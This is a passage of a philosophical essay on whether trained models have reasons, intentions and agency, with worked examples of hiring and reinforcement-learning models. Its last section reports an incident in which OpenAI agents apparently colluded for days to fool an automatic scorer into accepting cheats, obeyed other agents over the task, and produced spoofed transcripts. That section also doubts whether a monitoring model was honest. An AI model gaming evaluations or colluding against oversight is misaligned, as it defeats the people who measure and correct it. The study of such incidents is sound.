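In 2022, Baum, Susanne Mantel, Schmidt and Timo Speith set XAI the more demanding task of providing explanations that would let a human be responsible for a decision made with a model's help. They thought reason explanations were especially suited to this.

In Baum and colleagues' main example, Herbert is a personnel manager and April, a Black woman, is applying for a senior post at his company. A model ranks the applicants, but Herbert makes the final choice. If the model ranks April low because of her race and gender and Herbert follows the ranking, he discriminates against her without being in a position to know it. Baum and colleagues hold that he is then not directly responsible for discriminating, and that he is not indirectly responsible either if the system was accredited and he had good grounds to trust it.

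Things get worse when Herbert disagrees with the model's selection. He has read the applications himself and put April among the best three because she has good grades, relevant experience and a foreign language. The model leaves her out. It may be biased, or its selection may reflect a real tendency of people with this combination of strengths to leave soon for better jobs. Without an explanation he can't tell which, so his choice to follow or overrule the model is arbitrary. If he overruled it every time he disagreed, the company would gain nothing by having it.

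Herbert needs to find out what kind of disagreement he has with the model. In a *disagreement of fact*, they disagree about the facts themselves. Perhaps he has misread April's file and she has less experience than he thinks. In a *disagreement of relation*, they have the same facts but disagree about what those facts support, or how strongly. The pattern about people who soon leave creates this kind of disagreement, because it counts April's strengths against her. If Herbert learns what the model relied on, he can check the file in the first case and reconsider his own judgment in the second.

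All this assumes that a model has something like reasons to disclose. Baum and colleagues support this assumption with what they call a functional picture of motivating reasons, in which a motivating reason is information that plays a certain role in determining a system's output. The information can count in favour of the output "in the agent's eyes" without the system being aware of anything. They acknowledge that they use the term more loosely than usual.

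They are stricter than Zerilli in one respect. A reason explanation may leave out most of what affected the output, as human explanations do, but it may mention only factors that contributed. In the prisoner's case, this rules out race as the model's reason, which seems right.

It is harder to see how a method could meet this condition for an opaque model. Baum and colleagues list three obstacles: the model may not do anything like reasoning, its reasoning may be hidden from us, or its reasoning may be too complicated to understand. They suggest that a method like LIME could approximate the model with a simpler system to which we can properly attribute reasons. If the original model does no reasoning, they think we can still interpret its behaviour from outside. But then the reasons may belong only to the simpler system. An interpretation could match every output and still misdescribe what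 contributed to it, which is what they wanted to rule out.

The looser definition also applies to the clerk's printed card. Information about missed payments plays a role in determining the total, so the card has a motivating reason in the functional sense. Mantel's own account of acting for a reason, by contrast, requires a belief, a motivation and the competence to connect them. Baum and colleagues could accept that the card has reasons, only uninteresting ones. But that would change the meaning of "motivating reason", and a defender of the no-reasons argument could agree with everything they say about models and still hold premise 2 in the original sense of the term.

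### Two hiring models with the same counterfactual

The functional picture does distinguish roles that simpler explanations conflate. In a further version of the example, April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. The model gives the degree no weight because of the bribe. Baum and colleagues call a fact that removes another fact's force a "disabler". The model also treats the bribe as a reason against hiring her, as a sign of poor character. Herbert also gives the degree no weight, but he counts the bribe in her favour, because he isn't very scrupulous and thinks a rich, well-connected family would be an asset to the company.

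Suppose Herbert gets only the counterfactual explanation that the model would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed the university. He can't tell whether the bribe cancelled the degree as a reason to recommend her, counted against her, or did both. Yet he agrees with the model about one of these and disagrees about the other.

Two small models show the problem precisely. Let *Y* be 1 if an applicant has a Yale degree, *B* be 1 if someone paid a bribe to get the applicant admitted, and *E* be 1 if the applicant has relevant experience. Each variable is otherwise 0. Each model recommends hiring anyone who scores at least 1.

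- The cancelling model scores 2*Y*(1 − *B*) + 2*E*. A bribe wipes out the two points for the degree and has no other effect.
- The subtracting model scores 2*Y* − 2*B* + 2*E*. The degree keeps its two points, and the bribe takes two points off.

April has a degree but no experience, and her parents paid a bribe. Tom, another applicant, has experience but no degree, and his parents also paid a bribe. The table gives the results for both of them and for the three profiles that each differ from April's in one respect.

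| Profile | *Y* | *B* | *E* | Cancelling model | Subtracting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, reject | 0, reject |
| April without the bribe | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2, hire | 2, hire |
| April with experience | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2, hire | 2, hire |
| April without the degree | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, reject | −2, reject |
| Tom | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2, hire | 0, reject |

Both models reject April, and both would have hired her without the bribe. Herbert couldn't tell the models apart even if he learned the verdict for every possible single change to her profile. Of the eight possible profiles, only Tom's gets different verdicts from the two models. The cancelling model hires him because he has no degree for the bribe to cancel, while the subtracting model counts the bribe against him and rejects him.

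The scores contain more information than the verdicts. If Herbert deletes April's degree, her score stays at 0 in the cancelling model and falls to −2 in the subtracting one, so he can tell whether the degree still raised her score despite the bribe. But he has to know to run this test, and someone who only wants to know what would have got April the job has no reason to run it.

LIME doesn't automatically solve the problem, because a weighted sum can't represent one item cancelling another. The subtracting model is already a weighted sum, so LIME could reproduce it exactly. For the cancelling model, the closest weighted sum across all eight profiles, if they count equally, is 0.5 + *Y* − *B* + 2*E*. This sum takes a point off for any bribe, but the model doesn't penalize bribery in general. If LIME gives increasing weight to profiles like April's, the bribe's coefficient approaches −2 and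 the degree's approaches 0. Herbert would read that April's degree was worthless and that the bribe counted heavily against her. The numbers would be accurate near April's profile, but he would draw the wrong conclusion about Tom.

Baum and colleagues are therefore right that an explanation should state the role each fact plays, and that one counterfactual often fails to do so. But it doesn't follow that the model has reasons in the ordinary sense. To understand the cancelling model, Herbert needs to know only that the formula ignores the degree if there was a bribe. The clerk's card could carry the same instruction, "two points for a degree, unless there was a bribe", and the card would still have no motives. Cancelling and subtracting are different ways of calculating, and we can describe the difference in the vocabulary of reasons without supposing that anyone thought the bribe mattered.

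### Causes without a point of view

Graff published his reply to Zerilli and to Baum and colleagues in the journal *Minds and Machines* in August 2025. He discusses the two main kinds of views about reason explanations one at a time.

On causal or dispositional views, such as Davidson's, a trained model has some of what is needed to act for a reason. It has states that cause its outputs, and dispositions such as the cancelling model's disposition to hire Yale graduates unless there was a bribe. Graff finds it unclear how such states could supply the normative attitude of taking something to count in favour of the output. In the cancelling model, the factor (1 − *B*) is 0 when there was a bribe, so the degree adds nothing to the sum. To say that the model *took* the bribe to devalue the degree is to claim more than this, much as Boghossian's taking condition requires more than one belief causing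 another.

Defenders of the functional picture can say that to take debts as a point against a loan is just to be in a state with a certain role in one's decisions, in people as well as in machines. But the role is far richer in a person. A loan officer who takes an applicant's debts to count against him will check whether the debts are real, drop the objection if she learns that he has paid them off, and raise it if a colleague wants to approve the loan. In SmartCredit, an entry about debts changes a number. A functionalist about taking something as a reason can therefore still think that SmartCredit doesn't do it.

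Graff's premise is only that it is unclear whether models have such attitudes, so they may still have them. Those who claim that they do must still prove it, and LIME can't provide that proof because it doesn't look inside the model. Other research might. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* reports the philosopher David Chalmers's proposal that researchers should describe the inner workings of networks using propositions that state a system's goals and its models of the world. Chalmers called this "highly nontrivial" and said there were no broad and reliable techniques for it yet. If someone found such techniques, and they revealed states with enough of the right role, Graff's objection would be much weaker for that system.

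Interpretative views explain a decision by what was good about it from the decision-maker's perspective. Graff says this kind of explanation has two conditions: the decision-maker must have recognisable concerns and beliefs, and whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer normative "why" questions about the decision-maker accurately. He argues that black-box models, and the methods for explaining them, meet neither condition.

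If Herbert asks a human recruiter why she rejected April, she might say that people like April soon leave. If he asks why that matters, she can answer that replacing senior staff is expensive and that she wants to save the company money. If he asks the same about the model, the only available answer is about what the *company* wants. The wolf classifier is an even clearer case. A reader of the explanation might supply the thought that snow is a sign of wolves because wolves live in cold places, which would make the classification look sensible. But the network has learned a correlation between pixels and a label, and nothing in LIME's output is evidence that the network has any view about where wolves live.

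Zerilli might answer that the classifier wants to label the picture correctly. A desire merely to assign a label is too trivial to explain what seemed good about "wolf", because any label would satisfy it. A desire to assign the *correct* label would explain more, but correctness was the programmers' standard, and the training rewarded agreement with their labels however the classifier reached it.

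The requirement applies to the person who gives the explanation, so it doesn't exclude everything without language. A dog's owner can correctly say why the dog brought its lead and why it wants to go out. A classifier seems to have no concerns for anyone to report. That is a good argument about SmartCredit and the hiring model, but it would need further support before it applied to a system that pursues a goal as circumstances change.

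Graff takes a more general position in his doctoral thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons* (March 2026). He is unconvinced by the main accounts of whether AI systems can have moral reasons, and proposes his own, inspired by Wittgenstein. On this account, neither present systems nor those of the foreseeable future have moral reasons, because they don't share in our "form of life". Having reasons then depends on taking part in human practices, so no discovery about a network's internal states would be enough to change the conclusion. Anyone who thinks that dogs and toddlers act for reasons will ask how much of our form of life they have to share, and the same question applies to machines.

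The thesis also contains a formal model of moral reasoning, which Graff calls numeric default logic. It treats reasons as the premises of rules that hold unless something defeats them, and gives numbers to the premises and the rules so that a program can add the reasons up. Graff notes that the model resembles a neural network, and sketches how a program could learn the numbers by the method used to train networks. Such a system would explicitly represent reasons, their weights and their interactions. This is consistent with Graff's scepticism about machine reasons, because a system can calculate with our reasons, as the cancelling model does in a small way, without having any of its own.

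### Whether success shows responsiveness to reasons

In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, the defenders Schmidt, Baum and colleagues have since made the stronger claim that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons and reasoning. They start from the premise that we use AI systems because they work so well for us. Schmidt gave a talk on this at a March 2026 workshop. According to the programme, Utrecht University's *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2026), she holds that such explanations can be "genuine descriptions of what drives system outputs" and not just convenient fictions.

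Their 2022 work suggests how one might infer from a system's success that it responds to reasons. They say that a system that works well responds to facts that are normative reasons across a broad range of situations, so its good recommendations are not just luck. If a hiring model keeps picking people who turn out to be excellent, even when the jobs and applicants change, something must explain its success. A natural explanation is that the model responds to the facts that make people good at their jobs.

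The argument has some force, but its strength depends on how varied the successes are. The wolf classifier would have worked well as long as its users photographed wolves in snow, and the pneumonia system could predict recovery accurately because of a treatment that was not among its inputs. Each succeeded on familiar cases by using a feature that was not a reason for its output. Success on deliberately varied cases, such as huskies in snow and wolves on grass, would be much better evidence that a model responds to the right facts.

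Even that would show only that the model's outputs match what the normative reasons favour. A thermostat reliably turns on the heating when it's cold, and the cold is a good reason to do so, but the thermostat doesn't act for that reason. To conclude that the model has motivating reasons in the ordinary sense, one has to add either that acting for a reason is just responding reliably to it, which returns to the functional picture, or that this particular model does something more, which requires evidence about it beyond its success.

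The introduction to *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (2025), an interview, raises a different doubt, which is that current AI systems plausibly lack "two-way powers", meaning roughly the power either to do a thing or to refrain from it. People have such powers, whereas a fragile glass breaks whenever something strikes it. SmartCredit resembles the glass, since it can't receive a file and decline to score it. But it is debatable whether acting for a reason requires the power to refrain. A mother who pulls her child out of the path of a car may be unable to do anything else, and she surely has a reason.

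For classifiers, then, Graff has the stronger argument about motivating reasons in the ordinary sense. Zerilli's case for short explanations still holds, and so does the demand that Herbert should learn which facts the model used and whether they cancelled, weakened or opposed one another. Neither depends on the claim that the model had motives or took anything to favour its output.

Graff's preference for causal explanations is open to dispute. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, proposes to interpret such explanations in non-causal terms. In the cancelling model, the formula implies that April's score would be 2 without the bribe, just as the rules of arithmetic imply that doubling a whole number makes it even. We don't need to know anything about the computer that does the sum. It hardly matters for Herbert's purposes which description is right, because either way he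 can check the claim by changing April's file.

The choice between describing causes and describing reasons matters more. Gyevnar and colleagues' driving study gives some support to Graff's worry about over-reliance, since people trusted explanations more when they seemed to concern the car's goals. If a hiring system reports that it had "concerns about April's integrity", Herbert may assume that it weighed her character as a colleague would, and that it would notice if the bribe turned out to be a rumour. He is more likely to ask where the entry about the bribe came from if the system reports that the entry took two points off her score.

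## Which trained systems might be agents

Premise 3 of the no-reasons argument is that trained models are not intentional agents. By Dennett's definition, a model is an intentional system if people can predict its behavior well enough by treating it as a rational agent, whatever goes on inside it. Those who find this definition too generous usually want to know how the model came to behave as it does, or what it would do if circumstances changed. SmartCredit and a program that has learned to play a game differ on both points, and a chatbot is harder to classify.

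### States that control behaviour because of what they indicate

Fred Dretske held that an action is behaviour governed by thought, and tried to explain what "governed" means. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates the theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. At first this state has no special connection with pecking. But the bird pecks at things as it explores, the red pellets taste good, and it comes to peck whenever it is in that state. The state now causes the pecking because it coincided with red pellets in the past.

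Dretske requires three things for a type of output to be an action:

- Some type of internal state correlates with a feature of the environment.
- The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
- It learns to do so partly because of the correlation.

If all three hold, Dretske says that the state represents the red pellets, and even that the bird "believes" they are in front of it. What the bird believes helps explain its pecking, because the correlation that gives the state its content is also why the state came to control the pecking. On Dretske's theory, we can decide whether a network's state is a belief by asking how it came to control the network's behavior, whether or not it resembles anything in a human brain.

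A thermostat fails the second condition because an engineer connected its metal strip to the heating and the thermostat learned nothing. Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should count but not evolution or design. One possible reply is that thermostats and plants would otherwise be agents. Butlin finds this reply simple but unsatisfying. He suggests that an agent may also need some independence from what its designers knew, and he accepts Dretske's learning requirement for the sake of argument.

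Trained classifiers do learn. Butlin's example is AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, some pattern of activity in the network comes to correlate with pictures of pandas. Because of this correlation, training keeps the weights through which the pattern produces the label "panda". AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions. SmartCredit probably does too, if some pattern of activity in it correlates with files that record missed payments, and if training linked that pattern to low scores because human assessors had given such files low scores. By Dretske's standard, it would then believe that Lucie paid late and give her a low score for that reason.

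Butlin concludes that Dretske's three conditions are too weak. AlexNet performs a function, but so does a heart, and neither pursues a goal. The conditions also don't determine whether the wolf classifier that relied on snow "believed" that there was snow or that there was a wolf, which would be different reasons for its answer. The pattern that led it to answer "wolf" was correlated with snow and, in the training photographs, also with wolves.

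### Learning what an action leads to

Butlin excludes AlexNet by comparing what each kind of training can teach. In reinforcement learning, unlike in supervised learning, a system's outputs affect the inputs it receives next. To get a high total reward, the system must therefore reach situations where more reward is available, rather than only collect the nearest reward.

Suppose that a program can pick up a coin, which earns 1 point and ends the game, or a key, which earns nothing but lets it open a chest worth 10 points. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the reward that will follow if the program takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each move the program corrects the estimate in the direction of the error

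*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward the program has just received, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the best action there by its current estimates, and *γ* is a discount on later rewards. Let *γ* be 0.9, let every estimate start at 0, and let the program correct the whole error each time. When it first picks up the key, the error is 0, because it receives no reward and both estimates in the formula are 0. Then it opens the chest, and the estimate for doing so rises to 10. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for the key rises to 9. The estimate for the coin never exceeds 1, so the program now takes the key, although picking up the key has never itself earned a reward.

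Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental and includes it in his definition of an agent. An agent must, at least sometimes, respond differently to different inputs, partly because of learning. The process that produces its outputs must also be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function must be to promote a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction.

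| System | Agent? | Butlin's ground |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | No | Its outputs don't affect its later inputs |
| DQN, which learned Atari games by Q-learning | Yes | It learned which actions lead to later reward |
| A planner whose programmer supplied the model of its environment | No | It doesn't learn |
| A program that learns which of several levers pays best | Generally not | Its situation never changes |
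| A reinforcement learner that stopped learning after training | Yes | Its outputs still result from the right kind of learning |
| A copy of a reinforcement learner, trained on examples of its behaviour | No | Its own training was not sensitive to instrumental value |

Some of these verdicts are surprising. The conventional chess program has one state that represents the board and another that ranks positions, which seemed to be what Davidson's account of acting for a reason requires. But Butlin does not count it as an agent, because its programmers gave it both states. AlphaZero would count as one because it learned from the results of its own games. Butlin considers basing agency on what happens at the moment of choice instead, but objects that this would not distinguish AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning before producing an output.

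It is harder to accept that the copy is not an agent. The copy could make every move that the original makes, and Dennett would have no ground for treating them differently. The issue is also practical, because developers often train a small language model to imitate a larger one. Butlin accepts the conclusion. He also considers a well-known thought experiment in which a perfect replica of a living adult forms by chance in a swamp, and he thinks the replica would not immediately be an agent. Anyone who finds this incredible will doubt that agency depends so heavily on history.

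Butlin's agents are also not yet the intentional agents of premise 3. He is describing "minimal" agency, and says his account of goals is not meant to capture what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act towards a goal rather than from habit. DQN illustrates this difference. If the designers changed the game so that opening chests reduced the score, DQN would keep opening them until further training corrected its estimates, because these estimates combine what an action leads to with how good the result is.

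R-Max, another reinforcement learner that Butlin discusses, learns two separate tables from experience, one of which situation follows each action and another of how much reward each situation brings. Before acting, it calculates several steps ahead and chooses the first action of the most rewarding sequence. If someone changed the reward table, R-Max would use the same information about its surroundings to go somewhere else. The two tables can vary independently, as Glock requires of an animal's beliefs and desires. This makes R-Max a much better candidate for an intentional agent than DQN, even though its tables only work in small, finite environments.

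### Language models before and after training by reward

Butlin holds that a language model trained only to predict the next token is not an agent. Like AlexNet, it is given the right answer after each prediction during training, and its predictions don't affect which text comes next. When people later use it to write, each token becomes part of the next input, so choosing a token for the sake of those that follow would help the model, but it didn't learn to do this in training. It might learn to look ahead to predict the next token better, but Butlin says even this would not be agency.

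Training by reward may make a language model an agent. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on human judgements of its answers, but he doesn't say whether it is an agent. That depends on what counts as one output. If each token is an output, early tokens change the input for later ones, and a reward for the whole answer gives the early tokens credit for what they led to. InstructGPT would then meet his definition of an agent. If the whole answer is one output, the model receives a prompt, answers and gets a reward, and the next prompt is unrelated to the last, which makes InstructGPT more like the program with the levers.

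Butlin treats a whole sentence as the output of a translation program, but that program compares complete sentences before selecting one. A chatbot fixes each token before generating the next, which is a reason to count each token as a separate output. However, only the model's own text changes between tokens, so this is a very limited form of interaction with an environment.

The doubt largely disappears for models trained on long tasks. Such a model writes a command, receives the result, writes another, and earns a reward only if the task succeeds. Its outputs affect its later inputs through an external computer system, and training favours commands that lead to success many steps later. By Butlin's definition these models are agents, though it remains open whether they have beliefs and desires.

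### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward and colleagues define the intention *with which* a system acts, without referring to the system's history. A person might, for example, sit down to write with the intention of finishing a paper. In the definition's simplest form, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

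Suppose a robot can either push a box off a path or wait. Pushing the box uses 1 unit of charge and makes a noise. A clear path is worth 3 units to the robot, and the noise is worth nothing. Waiting uses no charge and leaves the box where it is.

| | Value of pushing | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0 |
| If the path is sure to be clear | 2 | 3 |
| If the noise is sure to happen | 2 | 0 |

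Waiting would have been better if the path had been guaranteed to be clear anyway, so the robot pushed in order to clear the path. The robot would still have pushed if the noise had been guaranteed, so the noise was a side effect.

An agent can also have several reasons, none of them sufficient. Ward and colleagues imagine Alice, who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Say that each benefit is worth 2 to her and the gift costs 3. Giving is then worth 3 on balance, and guaranteeing any one benefit would make keeping the money worth only 2. Guaranteeing any two would make it worth 4. The full definition therefore allows *sets* of outcomes. If π is the agent's policy and π̂ an alternative, the agent intends an outcome that belongs to a set *Y* for which

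*E*(*U* under π) ≤ *E*(*U* under π̂, with *Y* fixed as π would have made it)

where *E*(*U*) is expected utility by the agent's own beliefs. *Y* must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller set would do. Each of Alice's three benefits belongs to a minimal pair, so she intends each of them. The charity's newsletter, which she also receives, belongs to none. A further clause fixes outcomes only in particular circumstances. It excludes luck, as when a video service gains viewing time because a user fell asleep with the app on.

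This definition assumes an agent with beliefs and utilities, so it can't show that a model is one. Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, which requires only that the system change its policy when someone guarantees the outcome. If the robot stopped pushing once the path was sure to be clear, an observer could infer that it had intended to clear the path, without knowing its utilities. They prove that the two versions agree if the system behaves optimally under any change to its environment and departs from the alternative policy only when it gains by doing so.

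Ward and colleagues illustrate the test with earlier experiments in CoinRun, a video game. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A second agent, which had been trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once a coin was within reach. By the test, this agent intended to get the coin.

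The first agent also shows a gap in Butlin's account, which can explain where a system's goal came from without identifying the goal. Butlin explains an agent's moves by the reward that such moves brought in training. This agent's reward came from coins, but its moves now depend on something else. Similarly, humans may have evolved a taste for sugar because it supplies energy, but someone who takes a second slice of cake seldom does it for the energy.

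Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023, by writing as a user who feared a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat the condition alone. When they added to the prompt that an ambulance was already on its way, so that help would come whatever GPT-4 said, it recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to make the user seek help.

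In another trial, the model was given the goal of making the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if the user had mentioned an apple. Any new sentence in a prompt may change a model's answer, whether or not it settles the outcome, so the apple case is a useful control that the aspirin trial lacks.

One result seems wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make an explosive. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it had no such intention. Or it may have recognised them all along, and the new wording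 led it to give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because it assumes that the experimenter and the system understand the situation in the same way.

Changes in behaviour are also too common to be a mark of agency. The definition concerns a change of *policy*, but Ward and colleagues assume that GPT-4 has changed its policy whenever its answer differs in meaning. By that standard, a thermostat intends to warm the room, because it leaves the heating off if a fire is already keeping the room warm. They acknowledge that the behavioural version covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it suits systems better the more they resemble rational agents. SmartCredit doesn't meet even this broad standard. If the bank had already decided to refuse Lucie, her score would still be 550, because her file contains nothing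 about what the bank will do with the score.

The test is therefore most useful for finding out which outcome a system's behaviour depends on, once there are other grounds for thinking that the system acts for reasons. It is then more informative than most explanation methods, because fixing an outcome shows whether the system's behaviour is for the sake of that outcome, whereas rerunning Lucie's file shows which inputs affect the score.

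### Agents as part of the best explanation

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, looks for those other grounds in how well different explanations work. He argues that a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from, and has intentional states that make the difference to what it does. An intention makes the difference only if the system would not have acted as it did without that intention, and would also have acted that way in similar circumstances with it. To find out whether a system meets these conditions, List asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to see it as such an agent.

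This resembles Dennett's view, but List suggests a way to make it less dependent on the interpreter. If the best explanation of a system treats it as an agent, this is *evidence* that it is one, just as the success of theories about gravity is evidence that gravity exists. The evidence could mislead, whereas for Dennett, there is nothing more to being an agent than being best explained as one.

One objection is that a language model has no stable states that could be beliefs, because it only produces text that fits the statistics of other text and may contradict itself from one prompt to the next. In reply, List cites Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that beliefs might be very useful for predicting tokens. People planning a route from Prague to Toronto do better with accurate beliefs, and a network trained to complete texts about such journeys might develop something similar as a by-product.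 Levinstein and Herrmann think whether this happens is largely an empirical question. As evidence, List cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that reliably encode where places are and when events happened.

Such neurons show that a model contains information, but a belief requires more. A printed atlas also contains information about where Prague is, yet it has no beliefs. To count as a belief, the information would have to be something the model uses, along with its goals, to decide what to do. Chalmers has called for techniques that would describe a network's inner workings in terms of its goals and how it represents the world. These would help identify beliefs far more than a list of neurons would.

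Beliefs and desires may be easier to identify in *language agents*, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly and store observations, goals and plans as ordinary sentences. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents have beliefs and desires on a wide range of theories. It argues that English is their language of thought, in Fodor's sense. Theories that define belief by its role in common-sense psychology also support the view that they have beliefs, because their designers built the stored sentences to play that role. Theories that tie belief to the detailed workings of human minds give the view less support, since language agents work very differently inside.

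Whether a stored sentence amounts to a belief could depend on how the system uses it. Storage alone is not enough, just as an entry in Lucie's file is not enough. If a language agent has stored "the shop closes at five", checks the time before setting out, and changes its plan when it learns that the shop closes at four, the sentence functions much as a belief would. An experimenter can test whether it does so reliably.

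Sceptics think this evidence falls well short of showing agency. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that there is no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. It examines an argument by Grindrod, who applies Ruth Millikan's theory of language. On this theory, words are about things if their function depends on a mapping between the words and the world, and Grindrod argues that a language model's words meet this standard. But even if they do, it doesn't follow that the model itself means anything by them or has any mental states. This is a good reply to using Grindrod's argument to show that models have beliefs, but it has less force against evidence about how a system revises its plans.

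Murray Shanahan, whom Ward and colleagues cite, warns against saying that AI systems "believe" or "intend" things. He has also proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. This fits the banana trial well, since one sentence in the prompt gave GPT-4 its "goal" and a different sentence could have given it another. An audience can use Othello's jealousy to predict what the actor playing him will do next, but jealousy is not the actor's own motive. A defender of premise 3 could likewise say that a chatbot's answers make sense in light of a character's reasons, but that the model itself has no reasons.

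The comparison between a model and an actor is weaker than it looks. An actor playing Othello has reasons of her own, such as wanting to perform well, and her own reasons also explain why she stops when the theatre catches fire. If a model has no reasons beyond those of the character it plays, it has no counterpart to the actor. When a model can run commands, its character's plans also have real effects, unlike Othello's. The more consistently a system pursues the same goal under different prompts and over long tasks, the less we learn by calling that goal part of a role.

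List doesn't claim to have settled whether any current system qualifies. He notes that Martela, who uses the same three conditions, argues that agents built on language models already have a kind of free will. List also thinks that the wish for explainable AI gives developers a reason to build systems with stable, belief-like and goal-like states. That may be so, but wanting explanations that cite such states is not evidence that those explanations are true of current systems.

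### Borrowed goals and the power to refrain

Someone might accept that a system has goals but deny that they are its own. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, imagines a program that monitors a user's mental health. When the signs are ambiguous, it overestimates the risk of self-harm and urges the user to seek help. Popa grants the program minimal agency because it acts by itself in an environment according to a norm, but argues that its caution makes sense only because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. An animal has goals such as survival without needing anyone to give it them, whereas an AI system at most sets itself sub-goals that serve goals people chose. *Active Inference* similarly holds that something done on another's behalf is not fully autonomous.

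The point matters because premise 3 concerns acting on one's *own* attitudes, but a goal can come from someone else and still be one's own. The loan officer wants the bank to get its money back because the bank employs her, but this goal is still her reason for refusing an applicant. Tracing an AI system's goal to its designers helps with Popa's main concern, which is who should answer for what the system does, but it doesn't show that the system lacks a motivating reason. Training also produces goals that nobody chose. The designers of the first CoinRun agent wanted it to collect coins, but it learned a different goal.

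Schmidt doubts that current AI systems have two-way powers, which are powers to do something or refrain from doing it. In *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* she gives the example of standing in front of an open fridge, where you can reach for the apple juice or decide not to. Following Helen Steward, she takes such powers to be distinctive of human action. A network with fixed parameters performs the same calculation whenever it receives the same input. Some chatbots answer the same prompt differently because the program picks at random among likely tokens, but this doesn't give them the power to refrain.

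List would reply that the argument from fixed parameters uses the wrong level of description. For him, an agent's options are the actions that are possible given its beliefs, goals and situation, described in those terms. There can be several even if the underlying circuitry allows only one outcome. A complete account of a person's brain might leave only one possible next step, yet economists and friends still explain what she does as a choice among options. The same holds for an AI system if the best explanation of it has this form, so fixed parameters alone don't rule out alternatives. Schmidt's claim could still be true for another reason, if current systems don't have the beliefs and goals that would make such a description apt.

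### The motive METR assigned to OpenAI's agents

These disputes became practical in the summer of 2026, when investigators had to explain why a large group of AI agents had done something nobody had asked for. OpenAI had been testing the agents, built on its language models, on cybersecurity problems, and an automatic scorer graded the results. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor from Redwood Research, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the motive they reconstructed was to understand how the scorer worked.

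The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* had earlier given a different explanation, that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test. Both explanations give the agents a goal and present their conduct as a means to it. In the new one, the goal is also a means to a further end. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, describes days of coordinated effort to trick the scorer into accepting cheats. If so, the agents wanted to understand the scorer in order to fool it, much as the man at the pump in Anscombe's example moves his arm in order to fill the tank.

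The evidence came largely from what the agents had written in their reasoning and in more than 70,000 messages to one another. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse this evidence because they did not have time to read it all by hand. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models they were investigating. They did not notice it lying in the analysis, but were not confident that they would have detected it if it had.

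The investigation had other weaknesses. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, calls the AI analysis "very credulous" and says the agents' own reasoning often swayed it (*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, The Indian Express). OpenAI limited the investigation to one week of an episode that had lasted two months. noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Even when nobody has tampered with a model's written reasoning, it is doubtful whether that reasoning shows what actually led the model to act.

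It is also unclear whose motive this was. Mother Jones quotes a line from one agent's reasoning: "We should obey collective". The agent tried to delay, then seems to have let the others convince it to run an experiment that would make it fail. This is evidence against the view that each agent only wanted a passing score for itself. But it also suggests that some agents helped because the others asked them to, whatever the group was trying to find out. People in organisations often act for such reasons, and a motive assigned to the whole group may be true of only some of its members.

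If OpenAI trained these agents by reward on long tasks, as is common, they are agents by Butlin's definition. List's approach also favours calling them agents, because doing so seems to explain their conduct better than any account of weights and tokens could. Neither approach establishes that they acted in order to understand the scorer. Investigators could test this directly with Ward and colleagues' method, because the two proposed motives lead to different predictions. They could run copies of the agents on the same problems, giving some a full description of the scorer and others the solutions. If the description stopped the unauthorised work and the solutions did not, that would be strong evidence for METR's account. They could guarantee a third group that the scorer would accept any answer. If these agents lost interest in how it worked, they had wanted to understand it only as a means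 of getting their answers accepted.

Such an experiment would have the same weaknesses as the trials with GPT-4. Telling an agent about the scorer changes its prompt as well as its situation, so a control group would need an equally long document with no useful information. The agents might also not believe what the investigators told them, which would be hard to explain on the view that they have no beliefs. But the experiment is feasible. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, to learn what "motives" led to such incidents and how training produced them.

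## Language models that state their own reasons

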